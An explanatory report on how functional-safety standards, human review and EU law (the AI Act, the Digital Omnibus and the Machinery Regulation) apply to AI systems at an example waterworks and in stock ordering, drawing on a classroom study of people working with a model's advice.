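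Testing can achieve more for a safety function that acts only occasionally. At level 2, such a function must fail on fewer than one in 100 occasions, and about 300 successes in a row would show that with 95% confidence. A company could stage 300 emergencies in a simulator or on a test rig, but it would still have to argue that they resemble real ones.

### How the safety standards deal with AI

Makers of ordinary safety equipment calculate the hardware's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, rather than running the equipment for 342 years. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes that remain until someone corrects them. IEC 61508 therefore requires developers to use methods such as written specifications, reviews and tests, with stricter requirements at higher safety integrity levels.

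These methods are hard to apply to a neural network, which gets its behaviour from data. Reviewers have no complete specification to check it against, and they can't read its weights line by line as they would a program's code. TR 5469 notes that the established functional-safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid its use.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their effect on the safety function. The waterworks could have examples of all of them:

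| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in the safety system | Shuts down a pump when it detects dangerous pressure |
| A2 | Supports the safety system without deciding | Checks whether the pressure sensors are working |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system | Generates tests for the shutdown software |
| C | Affects the safety system indirectly | Plans repairs, which changes how often the shutdown has to act |
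| D | Can't affect the safety system | Orders spare parts on a separate network |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing standards. For Class II, they have to identify and justify additional methods for the particular use. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. Deep-learning models usually fall into Class II or III. Flehmig and colleagues infer that current methods are probably insufficient for highly autonomous systems.

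At level D the class makes no difference, because engineers only have to show that the AI can't affect the safety system. That is much easier than showing that a network always makes safe decisions. Level D is the only level at which TR 5469 allows the AI to keep learning while in use. A company with a large neural network or a language model therefore has a strong reason to build the safety function from conventional parts that the AI can't affect.

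TR 5469 gives only guidance, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the first part covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development tool, and engineers are to use it with existing standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Carmakers already have a separate specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), but it doesn't apply to factories.

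### People who decide with a model's advice

Human review can catch some errors that no fixed limit would, such as an order that is plausible in size but ignores a lost shipment. Baek and colleagues tested this in a classroom with 69 volunteers, who each managed the stock of three products in a computer game, under a different arrangement for each product and in random order. Not everyone finished, so the results cover 187 games. The researchers also ran the model alone 100 times on each product.

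| Who placed the orders | Help available | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Operations research (OR) rule | None | 0.376 |
| Model | The rule's suggestion and a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person | The rule's suggestion | 0.466 |
| Model | The rule's suggestion | 0.482 |
| Person | The rule's suggestion, and the model's suggestion with its reasons | 0.534 |

People who made decisions with the model's advice did about 11% better than the model alone, a statistically significant difference. When people only gave the model occasional guidance, it did no better than it did alone, and perhaps slightly worse. A person who can comment only every four periods may notice a lost shipment several orders too late, and the model may also misapply the advice. Baek and colleagues note that a better way of giving guidance, or a stronger model, could change this result.

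The volunteers helped most visibly with the product whose shipments sometimes never arrived. The model sometimes followed the rule's suggestion for that product when it should have written off the missing goods, which shows that models, too, can rely too much on advice. With a blazer, people ordered less than the model suggested in summer and more as autumn approached.

Baek and colleagues compared the distribution of scores with and without the model's advice to test whether the average rose only because weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. If 80% of people would score 0.5 or less both alone and by copying the model, but only 40% score that low when they work with it, then at least 40% must have done better with the model than they or it would have done alone. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of people benefited, depending on the product. The average benefit was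 clearly positive for only one of the three products, and it was slightly negative for the blazer, where the model alone did well.

This is good evidence that attentive people can improve a model's orders, but weaker evidence about daily work. The volunteers managed one product at a time, with charts in front of them, and knew that researchers were recording their decisions, while a planner at a wholesaler may have 2,000 orders to approve in a week.

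### Over-reliance and lost skills

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the work they can and leave operators to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose the skill to take over because they seldom use it. One of her ironies is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator, may require the most spending on operator training.

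Later evidence also mostly suggests that adding a person isn't enough. Baek and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that teams of people and AI often perform no better than whichever of the two is stronger alone. They also cite a study of four supply-chain companies by Fildes and colleagues (2009), which found that planners' small changes to a computer's forecast tended to reduce accuracy, while large changes tended to improve it. Planners may make large changes only when they know something important, such as the date of a promotion. A company could therefore ask for a written reason for every change.

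A better model can make human review less worthwhile. Suppose 20 of a model's 2,000 weekly orders are bad and cost $500 each. A planner corrects 18 of them, which saves $9,000. She also makes 2% of the good orders slightly worse, at $20 each, which costs about $800. If a new model makes only two bad orders a week and she catches the same share, she saves an average of $900 and still costs about $800, not counting her wages. She will probably also be less alert when only one order in 1,000 is bad.

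The company could reasonably stop reviewing every order at that point, but only if something else would catch a rare, very expensive mistake. It would do better to send her the few orders where an error would cost most, or where the model and the formula disagree. A person would then still examine those decisions closely and have the final say, which is the arrangement that worked in the classroom.

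CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency with eight partner agencies, covers AI used in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when an AI fails. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. A technician who can recognise a bad bearing by its sound, for example, can use that to check the software's diagnosis.

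### What European law counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, and design the systems so people can oversee them. The overseers must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

An industrial system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The listed uses include AI as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The product rules cover AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift, if the law requires an outside body to assess that product.

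The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives companies more time to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The original Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

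Another law firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, explains that systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A waterworks that installs a system in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore avoid the duties for years. It is less clear how much retraining would count as a significant change.

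The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. The control system of a machine with such components must keep it within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

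The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act in which few of the Act's provisions apply directly. According to EUROGIP, a French workplace-risk body, the stated purpose is to simplify the rules through a "sectoral approach". The European Commission will write the AI Act's requirements into machinery law, and SRD Rechtsanwälte report that these additions must apply from 2 August 2028. For about a year and a half, safety components that use machine learning will therefore be subject to the Machinery Regulation but not to the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

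### What CISA and its partners advise

The agencies' advice is voluntary, but it is more specific than the law about how to connect AI to a plant. They expect predictive models in the layers that run equipment and language models mostly in the business layers above. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This supports using specialised models for control, although the agencies also doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

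CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent way in. A maintenance model can then read vibration data but can't move a valve, even if an attacker takes it over. They also advise companies to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional or manual control, and to log the AI's decisions separately from staff decisions.

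Where AI controls equipment directly, they want companies to limit how much it operates without human involvement, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Yokogawa's controllers move valves without approval for each change, so their use only loosely follows this advice. But the plants' conventional protection remains in place, and operators can take back control.

The agencies' worked example is a model that predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The only risk they list for wrong predictions is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be far more serious, especially if the company has cancelled its regular inspections.

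### Stock ordering and safety-related maintenance

The standards and the law treat AI systems mainly according to what happens when they fail. Three programs at the waterworks would probably be classified like this:

| Program | Likely result of an error | TR 5469 level | Under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders spare bearings | Wasted money or a late repair | D | Not high-risk |
| Plans routine pump repairs | Breakdowns and extra costs | C or D | Usually not high-risk |
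| Shuts down a pump at dangerous pressure | Burst pipe or injury | A1 | High-risk from December 2027 |

The Omnibus clarifies the distinction. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, AI used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience generally isn't a safety component, but it can become one if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. An ordering error can cost the wholesaler a lot, but financial loss isn't this kind of danger. Companies can therefore decide for themselves how much ordering risk to accept.

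Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends more on its use than on the type of model. A specialised network and a confined general model would both be high-risk if they made the shutdown decision, but not if they only ordered bearings. The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, but those don't make a customer's ordering system high-risk. Under Aguirre's proposal, by contrast, a general model acting on its own could lead to strict liability even in a warehouse.

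Classification by use works well when the use is stable, but maintenance software can become safety-related without any change to its code. Suppose the waterworks uses the software to plan repairs while technicians still inspect the relief valves every year. After two good years, a manager cancels the inspections because the software reports that the valves are healthy. If the software is wrong, a pipe can now burst. The waterworks should review the classification whenever it removes a human check, as well as when it changes the software.
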